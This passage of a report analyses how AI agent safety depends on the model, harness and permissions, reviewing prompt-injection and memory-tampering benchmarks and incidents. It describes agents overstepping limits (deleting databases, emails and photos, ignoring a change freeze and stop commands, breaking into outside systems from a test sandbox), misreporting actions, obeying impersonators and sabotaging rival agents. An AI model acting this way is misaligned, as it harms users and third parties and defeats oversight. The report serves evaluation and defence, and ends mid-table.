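Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a live OpenClaw installation on a Mac Mini, connected to a Gmail account, local files and a Stripe payment account in test mode. They defined 12 harmful outcomes. Half involved leaking information, such as a passport scan, and half involved actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding every recent charge. They ran four models in the same installation, one at a time, on 88 cases each. In 12 cases the agent's stored files were intact, and in 76 the researchers had tampered with its memory, its identity files (its rules and its owner's profile) or its skills. The agent failed a case if it went ahead without asking for confirmation.

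| Model | Failures with files intact | Altered memory | Altered identity files | Altered skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |

Within each row, the model, harness and permissions stay the same and only the stored files differ. Changing these files multiplied failure rates by about 2 to 5.5. Opus 4.6 kept the lowest rate in every column, but a buyer who expected a 10% failure rate would have been badly wrong once someone altered the files.

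The results for skills show that a model's training stops helping when the harness runs harmful code directly. Opus acted on harmful text that it read in 3.3% of cases, but it failed every time the harmful content was in a program that the harness ran. In *SafeClawBench*, a set of 436 attack tasks for three OpenClaw-type platforms and five models, malicious plug-ins also succeeded in every case, whichever model was running.

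Wang, Tu and colleagues also tried defences on Sonnet 4.5. When the agent's files were intact, a safety checklist that OpenClaw loaded at the start of each session cut its failure rate from 26.7% to 1.7%. This 25-point drop is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table. But when its skills had been altered, the agent still failed in 63.8% of cases. Telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files stopped most tampering but blocked legitimate updates about as often.

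Wei and colleagues wrote 120 cases of routine office work set in five kinds of workplace, including finance, healthcare and law. In each case, the agent worked in a sandbox for up to 64 conversation turns and met hostile content in either a skill file, an email or a web page. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1.

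Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other harnesses. Attacks succeeded in 48.6% of cases in Nanobot, a lighter program with similar tools, and in 45.8% in NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with isolated files and restricted network access. They conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and harness. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because a gap of 8.6 points could be chance with 120 cases, and other models might not shift in the same way.

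NemoClaw's isolation did not lower the overall attack success rate, probably because many attacks only required the agent to put false or private information into a document, which file and network restrictions do little to prevent. Conversation length had a clearer effect. In eight of the finance cases, attack success rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64 against Sonnet 4.6, and from 75.0% to 95.0% against GPT-5.1. A short test could therefore miss failures that appear after an agent has been running all day.

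*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with five commercial products based on it, using 205 test cases that covered 13 stages of a cyberattack, from scouting a network to destroying data. Overall success rates ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw. Most of the products used different models, though, so the differences could come from the harness, the model or both.

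Wang, Gao and colleagues ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a product of the company that makes the model. Attempts to spread to other machines on a network succeeded in 8.3% of cases in OpenClaw and 66.7% in KimiClaw. Attempts to obtain outside resources for an attack succeeded in 14.3% and 57.1% of cases, respectively. KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms. The researchers attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser control while the agent runs. An average category has only about 16 cases, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but they are much larger than the gap between Wei and colleagues' harnesses.

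### Ordinary requests with no attacker

An agent can also do harm when everybody is honest. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a privacy test with 117 scenarios set in six everyday apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, which is stored next to private shopping items. The agent fails if it includes anything the colleague should not see.

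Of the 15 agents tested, 12 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 98.3%, and was also the best at including the information the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused to act in 41.9% of the scenarios, so a low leak rate can mean that an agent is careful or that it often refuses to act.

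The main test gave each model the contents of the apps as text, but Goel and Gurevych also let two models operate the apps directly. Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs (43%) in which it completed a message or other output, compared with 14.0% of the scenarios it attempted in the text version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 8 of 10 such runs (80%), compared with 54.5% in the text version. There were few runs, but the results give no sign that the text version exaggerated the problem.

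New instructions also made a large difference here. Goel and Gurevych tried three alternative prompts on three models. One required the agent to state, before writing anything, who the recipient was and what would be appropriate to share with that person. Average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents included more of the information they were supposed to share.

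The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea examined whether two competent evaluators get the same answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the institutes' results on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria, then each built its own environment and ran three unnamed models ten times per task. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every data-handling criterion that applied.

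| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's environment | Singapore's tasks, Korea's environment | Korea's tasks, Singapore's environment | Korea's tasks, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Model B | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Model C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

For the same model and tasks, changing the environment moved the safety score by at most 7.5 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 51. Model B was the safest in both environments. On Singapore's tasks, its score for being both correct and safe was 58.3% in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in Korea's, but almost all of that gap came from task errors rather than unsafe behavior.

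Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce scores. Their data support this for task performance, but the safety results agreed fairly well. The two institutes' test environments had much in common, including the basic design of the agent and the model that judged the results. They differed much less than a system card's test environment differs from an OpenClaw installation with every account connected.

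### How much comes from the model, the harness and the permissions?

The studies count different failures, so their results can't be combined into a single percentage breakdown. Still, the choice of model made a large difference in all the tests of acting agents. This is good news for pre-release evaluation, because a model that does clearly better than others in one realistic setup will probably do better in a similar one. But Opus did much worse on sycophancy in Gringras's map-reduce harness, so it is risky to rely on this when the harness handles the task very differently.

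Switching to another harness with similar tools and instructions sometimes changed failure rates little, but altered memory, new instructions or a much longer conversation often moved them by 25 points or more. All of these can change while the user keeps the same model and harness, so an evaluator with a limited budget may learn more from testing one harness with a messy memory and a long history than from testing five freshly installed ones.

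The effect of permissions is harder to estimate because these studies mostly gave agents broad access. None compared the same agent with narrow and wide permissions, although NemoClaw's restrictions come close. Permissions mainly determine which mistakes are possible and how much damage they do, while the model and its instructions more strongly influence how often the agent makes them.

### From attack rates to everyday risk

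An attack success rate measures how often well-made attacks succeed once they reach the agent. The everyday risk also depends on how often such attacks arrive, which these studies do not measure. Email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw succeeded 45% of the time. If one in 10,000 emails the bookkeeper's agent reads contained an attack like those of Wei and colleagues, the agent would fail about once in 22,000 emails. If someone targeted the bookkeeper and sent one such attack every day, the agent would probably fail within the week.

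The researchers also chose or refined their cases to be difficult. Wei and colleagues improved their attacks over several rounds. Wang, Tu and colleagues sent the tampering requests to the agent and installed the harmful skills themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to gain access. Wang, Gao and colleagues counted some routine administrative tasks as attacks, such as listing a computer's network connections. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which trial agents leaked, and they advise readers to use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate risk in real use.

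A determined attacker may succeed more often than some of these studies found. Wang, Tu and colleagues altered only one part of the agent's stored files at a time, and they expect combined changes to work better. But all the named models in these studies are older than those in the September 2026 system cards, and newer models may fail less often.

The Singapore and Korea tasks come closest to a normal working day, yet Models A and C broke at least one data-handling rule in 43% to 64% of runs, depending on the tasks and environment. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and pressed for the supplier's name and prices. Both models completed that task but also broke a safety rule in every run in Singapore's environment. These rates are high partly because every task contained information to withhold, and one slip was enough for a run to count as unsafe. Counted rule by rule,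 the two models complied 80% to 88% of the time. For the bookkeeper, a slip such as an agent copying a private note into a client email is probably a more common risk than a deliberate attack.

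## What has gone wrong when agents ran with broad access?

An agent's failure in a test harms nobody, but in real use the damage depends on the failure itself and on what the agent can access, whether anyone can stop it, and whether another copy of the data exists. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to separate these factors. The most fully documented incident involved PocketOS, a small software company whose founder and hosting provider both published accounts.

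### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a login credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

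To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send Railway a single command deleting the volume, which held the live database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

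Nobody had time to intervene. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway replied through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The reply confirms the command but disputes two of Crane's points. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also feared that no recent backup had survived. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

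Railway restored the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this happened 30 minutes after his team connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Accounts differ on how much came back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also reports an apparently full recovery. The reported gap matches what Crane described on Saturday, before Railway found the offsite copies, so a full recovery seems more likely. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

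Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model composes such an answer afterwards from the text available to it, so the answer is weak evidence of what caused the action. One quoted rule is still informative, because it forbade destructive "git commands" (commands for managing versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent would have had to extend the rule to cover it, as most engineers would have done.

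The incident began with the model's poor judgment, since nobody had asked for a deletion and the token was meant for something else. The token's excessive permissions made the deletion possible. Railway's older API carried it out immediately, while Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Cursor's harness did not block the command, although its documentation advertises guardrails against destroying live systems. Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands. A narrower token or a delayed deletion would have prevented the crisis even if the model had made the same mistake.

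A pre-release evaluation could have caught part of this. An evaluator can leave a stray token in a sandbox and check whether the agent uses it, but would have no particular reason to reproduce Railway's old API or Crane's token. Railway had its own tests. Cooper's first public reply to Crane included "We have evals for this", and Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of the agent built into Railway's dashboard, but Crane was using another company's agent, which bypassed the dashboard.

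### Deleted emails, photographs and a cloud service

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched an OpenClaw agent begin mass-deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

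The clearest fault was in the harness, which gave Yue no working way to stop the agent remotely. If her permissions had let the agent archive emails but not delete them, she could have restored everything. Even if a model developer had tested its model in OpenClaw, the test could have missed this fault if it recorded only whether the agent started deleting emails, not whether its owner could stop it.

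Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe four cases in which agents from large or well-known companies damaged files or live systems.

| Agent | Task | What the agent did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Programming, under an explicit freeze on changes | Deleted a company founder's live database | The founder learned of it after the deletion was complete |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Fix a bug | Chose to delete and recreate a live environment | An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours |
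| Google's Antigravity, 2025 | Clear one project's cache (temporary files) | Deleted an entire drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin | Attempts at recovery largely failed |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork, 2026 | Tidy a desktop | Removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs | The user could not see which files were going until the folder disappeared |

These incidents had different causes. In the Replit case, the model disregarded a direct instruction to freeze changes, and the configuration allowed this because the freeze was only an instruction. A read-only database login would have enforced the freeze whatever the model did.

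The problem in Kiro's case was mainly permissions. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to a live system, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed that check. A model developer's safety test would not include one company's internal approval rules, but Amazon could have tested whether an agent with an engineer's access could bypass them. It tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

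The Antigravity and Cowork incidents happened in harnesses that Google and Anthropic make themselves, so they count against the idea that trouble starts when users leave the developer's own product. Both tasks were ordinary, and in both the model misjudged what it should delete. Limiting Antigravity to the project's folder would have contained the mistake. Cowork needed access to the desktop to tidy it, so a list of proposed deletions or a separate backup would have been better protection there.

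Both mistakes would be easy to reproduce in a sandbox by asking an agent to clean up one folder and counting what it deletes outside that folder. Anthropic's prompt-injection test in Cowork would not reveal this kind of error, though OpenAI's office tests for unrequested harm come closer to doing so.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

Some of the people affected had no connection with the agent. In one case from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was testing what it could do with a gym's booking API and removed another member from a waitlist. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

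The model showed poor judgment by experimenting on a live system that other people relied on. The gym's software was also too permissive, since it evidently let one member's agent change another member's booking. The usual protections for users would not have helped, because a sandbox on the user's laptop has to let the agent reach the booking site, and a backup of the user's files would not contain another member's place in a queue. A test with simulated tools could cover this setup, but only if it included other members and checked what happened to them.

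Another agent, built on OpenClaw, submitted code to an open-source project. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. It needed only a web search and somewhere to publish, not passwords or private files. The harness let it publish the post without a person reading it first. Refusal tests would probably miss this behaviour because the task, contributing code, was harmless.

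PocketOS's failure also spread beyond the company. The rental firms had not chosen Cursor, and their customers had probably never heard of PocketOS.

### Twenty researchers and six OpenClaw agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents broad access and recorded what happened, whereas incident reports work backwards from the damage. Their six OpenClaw agents had email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine in the cloud, away from anyone's personal files, where it could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights.

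Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. In many of the eleven cases the study describes, an agent obeyed a stranger as if the stranger were its owner. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank details.

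The agents also had trouble verifying who was speaking. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent refused him in the channel where they had already been talking, because it noticed that his user ID had not changed. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access. The problem was largely in the harness. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on every service.

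Another case shows that missing tools can make broad access more dangerous. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could run any command. After she pressed it and confirmed twice, it reset the entire email setup on its machine. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. An agent that could delete single emails but had less access otherwise would probably have done less harm.

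Some failures involved no deception. Two agents told to reply to each other's messages did so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which cost little, but nothing in the setup would have ended the exchange. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported success.

The agents resisted obvious attacks. They refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and they rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Plain requests with a plausible story often worked better. This suggests a model can do well on familiar injection tests and still give a stranger its owner's mail, although the researchers did not compare the two kinds of attack systematically.

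Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The researchers also chose their targets freely, so the cases do not show whether Claude or Kimi was safer. OpenClaw was at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. Humans prompted most of what the agents did, so the study is better evidence about agents that strangers can talk to than about agents working alone for weeks.

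### What users complain about most

Dramatic deletions are a small part of what goes wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI. A language model searched the posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, some of which appear below.

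| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Went beyond the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 2.5% |
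| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |

Exceeding scope and acting without asking together make up 11.7% of the reported failures. The categories overlap. Replit's agent, for example, ignored an explicit instruction and also took a consequential action without asking. The 4.2% figure therefore probably leaves out some cases that most people would call acting without permission.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues selected 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in two public AI incident databases, which draw mostly on press reports. They assigned each incident to one or more of 12 types of failure. The most common, found in 261 incidents (38%), was "boundary violation", in which the system did more, or reached further, than its user understood.

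This is five times Mittal and colleagues' figure for exceeding scope, but the two figures measure different things. Wang, Zhu and colleagues define an agent broadly, and 65% of their incidents involved systems with little autonomy. They counted it as a boundary violation when an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin after she asked for a more professional headshot. They also counted each incident under every type of failure that applied, while Mittal and colleagues' percentages are shares of all failures.

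About 38% of incidents involved boundary violations at both high and low autonomy. In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), people could see the failure but had no meaningful opportunity to stop it before it took effect, compared with only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (1%). Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases are not a representative sample and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent. A higher rate at high autonomy still makes sense, since an agent that works alone can finish a deletion before its user looks at the screen.

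### Why these reports cannot give an incident rate

We can't calculate an incident rate from either study, because neither has the total number of times people used an agent. Mittal and colleagues found that 7.5% of reported failures involved exceeding scope, but we can't infer from this how often agents exceed their scope across all tasks.

Dividing the number of reported failures by the number of posts still does not reveal which models fail more often. About 4.4% of posts in the ClaudeAI community described a failure, compared with about 1.2% in LocalLLaMA, a community for people who run models on their own computers. This could be because Claude users delegate more work, or because LocalLLaMA's members spend more of their time discussing hardware and new models.

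The number of failures is uncertain too. People post about what annoys or frightens them, and they cannot report what they never noticed. The language model that sorted the Reddit posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample. Companies may not disclose an embarrassing deletion, while a single dramatic case can get a lot of attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib.

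Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents to test how well complaints reflect experience. They first asked each person to recall a failure, then described five types and asked which ones the person had experienced. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read a description of it had encountered it. Across all 23 categories, there was almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. The participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

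The survey comes closer to measuring how common failures are. Five of the 17 people asked had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of the 14 asked had seen an agent expose information. But these figures count anyone who had ever seen such a failure. Both groups were small and made up of heavy users, and someone who runs agents every day may have had thousands of chances to see one.

Incident databases are incomplete in other ways. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 entries their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in their collection. If the other unselected entries are similar, they missed more than 200 relevant incidents in the same two databases. Summaries can also leave out later developments. Their summary of the PocketOS incident describes the agent deleting the database and every backup in its volume, but does not mention that Railway later recovered the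 data.

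## Should safety evaluations include misconfigured agents?

Several of these incidents required both a bad decision by the model and a setup that let the decision take effect immediately. Pre-release evaluations mainly test for bad decisions. People disagree about whether they should also recreate bad setups.

An agent is misconfigured when it has more access than its task needs, or too little isolation, in a setting where its mistakes can do lasting harm. One such setup included the token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. Running an agent in bypass mode inside a disposable container without passwords would not count as a misconfiguration. Developers could test the misconfigurations that users commonly create, or evaluate only the model and leave permissions to security practice. They could also publish the configuration they tested and claim safety only within it.

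### The case for testing common misconfigurations

Developers can foresee many misconfigurations. Anthropic knew by the summer of 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that developers "can anticipate the likely deployment types of their models". If a company knows that many customers switch off a safeguard, a test with the safeguard on is of little use to those customers. The EU's AI Act also expects providers of some systems to consider foreseeable misuse.

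Anthropic warns in *Trustworthy agents* that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through "a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool, or an exposed environment". *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 sandboxed cases. It divided an agent's life into six phases, from setting up the harness to recovering from an incident, and found that setup was the most vulnerable phase in all three harnesses. The models' safety ranking also changed markedly from one harness to another.

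A weighted average gives an idea of how much a test can miss when it leaves out a common configuration:

R = Σ p(c) · r(c)

Here c is a configuration, p(c) is its share of all sessions, r(c) is the share of those sessions in which the agent fails, and R is the overall failure rate. Suppose that 75% of sessions are supervised and fail 0.1% of the time, while the 25% in bypass mode fail 1% of the time. The 25% comes from Claude Code, but both failure rates are invented. Then:

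R = 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% = 0.075% + 0.25% = 0.325%

A developer that tested only supervised sessions would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, less than a third of the real rate. It would expect 100 failures in 100,000 sessions, but there would be 325, including 250 in bypass mode.

The gap between the tested and overall failure rates depends on how much riskier the untested configuration is. If bypass mode fails k times as often as supervised use, the overall rate is 0.75 + 0.25k times the tested one. That is 3.25 times when k is 10, but only 1.25 times when k is 2. Nobody has published k for any of the main products, and it could be below 1 if people mostly use bypass mode for simple jobs in containers. A rare configuration affects the overall rate much less. One that accounts for 1% of sessions would have to fail about 226 times as often as supervised use to raise the overall rate to 3.25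 times the tested one.

### How severity changes the choice of tests

This average counts a lost draft and a lost database as one failure each. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluations that record only whether the agent finished its task. Such a score does not distinguish a small syntax error from the deletion of an entire Git branch, which can hold weeks of work. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the usual safety engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of a hazard with its severity.

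To account for severity, an evaluator can multiply each term by s(c), the average damage per failure. Suppose nearly all bypass sessions run in containers, but 1% of all sessions run in bypass mode on a machine that holds the password to a live customer database. In the table, the failure rates are the same as above and the damage figures are invented.

| Configuration | Sessions | Failures | Hours of work lost per failure | Total hours lost |
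|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75,000 | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| Bypass mode in a container | 24,000 | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| Bypass mode with a live database password | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

The sessions with the database password account for 3% of the failures but 94% of the damage. An evaluator who picks configurations by damage rather than by number of failures would therefore test the machine with the password instead of the container.

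Severity is hard to quantify. Anthropic graded harm in flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale ranks harms, but a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 7, so the scores can't go directly into the formula. The damage also depends on facts a model developer can't see, such as whether the user has a backup. PocketOS's loss shrank considerably once Railway found its offsite copies.

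### Risks of testing with wide access

Tests of permissive setups can do harm. To learn what an agent does with open internet access, an evaluator has to provide that access or a convincing imitation of it. *AI Safety* (2026) compares several evaluations that went wrong. In one, a configuration error connected Anthropic's test machines to the public internet, although the agents had been told that internet access was impossible. The agents then broke into real systems that had weak passwords or none. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, reports that three outside organisations were affected.

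OpenAI gave its test agents limited internet access to download software packages, and the agents used the download service to reach other sites. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent could open online accounts and contact real people. It tried to get harmful code into a software project and kept pressing the project's maintainer after the code was recognised as harmful.

Specialists made these mistakes, which is also evidence that misconfiguration is common and worth studying. But the mistakes are a good reason to test agents with wide access on simulated accounts and services first, even though a model may detect the simulation.

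### The case for leaving permissions to security practice

The Frontier Model Forum argues that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, but that conventional controls work well on the environment in which an agent runs and on the tools it can use. A read-only login, for example, prevents deletions whatever the model does, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour. The forum therefore divides the work. Model developers defend against problems such as prompt injection, organisations that offer agents restrict access and isolate the agents, and users decide how much to permit.

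Anthropic's *Security model*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a similar division of responsibility for customers who run an agent's sandbox themselves. The customer has to secure the sandbox and limit its network access, and Anthropic does not inspect the software image the customer builds it from.

There are also far too many configurations to test, since ten settings with three options each give 59,049 combinations. And if an agent deletes a database with a password it should never have had, it is hard to say whether the result counts against the model, the harness or the person who left the password where the agent could find it. Testing every model in the same fixed setup at least allows a fair comparison.

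In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea behind this kind of test. Their argument could support testing whole configurations, or equally support leaving safety to the people who run the agents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that the question is practical, since some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. That seems right for PocketOS, where either a more careful model or a narrower token would have been enough.

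### Problems that permissions leave open

Kanchi objects to relying on permissions mainly because they are nearly always broader than the task. An organisation grants permissions by role and changes them slowly, while tasks can change every hour. An agent that maintains software may be able to cancel any job in a project, even when its current task concerns only one. Kanchi considers it unachievable at scale to match permissions to each task. That is probably too pessimistic for one person's laptop, where a sandbox holding a single project comes close, though Kanchi excludes tightly sandboxed agents from the argument. The Frontier Model Forum lists granting permissions for one task and then withdrawing them as an open research problem.

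In Kanchi's main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release on a shared platform. Each could cancel the other's jobs but was assigned only its own. Kanchi kept the permissions fixed and changed how the harness presented the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 never interfered when the harness did not list interference as an option, although they always had the tool to do it. When the harness listed the option, stated what the agent would gain and rewarded it for beating its rival, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, faced the same conditions 100 times and never interfered.

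A security review that checked only permissions would have found no difference between the harmless and harmful setups. In a second simulation, two agents handled security incidents and competed for priority. A monitor blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident, but an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit. Better permissions would not have prevented this. The experiments used artificial contests with strong incentives, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in offices.

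The number of configurations is also less of an obstacle than it appears, because many pose the same risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Sorting configurations by which of these three features they have gives eight groups, and also sorting them by whether a person approves the agent's actions gives sixteen. The bookkeeper's agent belongs to the riskiest group, along with most OpenClaw installations connected to email. An evaluator could test a few typical setups from that group and skip thousands of safer ones.

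Another approach is to have a program search for dangerous configurations. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) did this for agents modelled on OpenClaw. The researchers collected the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and had a model propose two to five harmful actions for each. For a skill that controls a loudspeaker, for example, one harmful action was raising the volume to unsafe levels. The search began with a fresh installation. In each round, a language model proposed five harmless-looking changes to the agent's files, such as its personality, its notes about the user or its scheduled tasks. The changes could not request the harmful action or hide instructions. The researchers then ran each version with simulated tools and used promising versions as starting points for later rounds, up to a limit of 25.

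The search found configurations that led agents to take 39.2% of the 1,590 harmful actions, and at least one harmful action in 75.1% of the skills. It needed eight rounds and changes to 2.5 files on average. A separate model rated only 8.2% of the successful configurations as malicious. More severe actions were no harder to produce. The success rate was 33.8% for actions rated 3 out of 5 for severity and about 45% for those rated 4 or 5. Agents sometimes took a vague instruction in its most extreme sense, or made a mistake with a tool and then made things worse trying to fix it. They acted without confirmation more often on scheduled tasks than on direct requests.

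These percentages describe what a determined search can find, not the configurations people actually have, so p(c) remains unknown. The large study also used one fairly small open model, Gemma 4 31B. Such a search is still useful because, as Shapira and colleagues say of their own experiment with OpenClaw, one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a weakness, while showing robustness takes extensive evidence. A developer that finds a harmful configuration can fix the cause without knowing how many people use it.

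### What agents do when nothing stops them

Evaluators can attribute results more easily if they leave access unrestricted in every run and change only the model or the harness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, measures out-of-authorization actions, which an agent is technically able to take but the user did not authorise.

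Zhang and colleagues began with 44 real cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions lay outside it. In one case, a user asked an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent solved the problem but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers turned the cases into 286 tasks by varying the field of work, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. In every task, the agent could finish without the forbidden action, though that action would also work.

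The experiment covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Harness averages ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%, but the choice of harness made a larger difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took a forbidden action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

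| What the researchers compared | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
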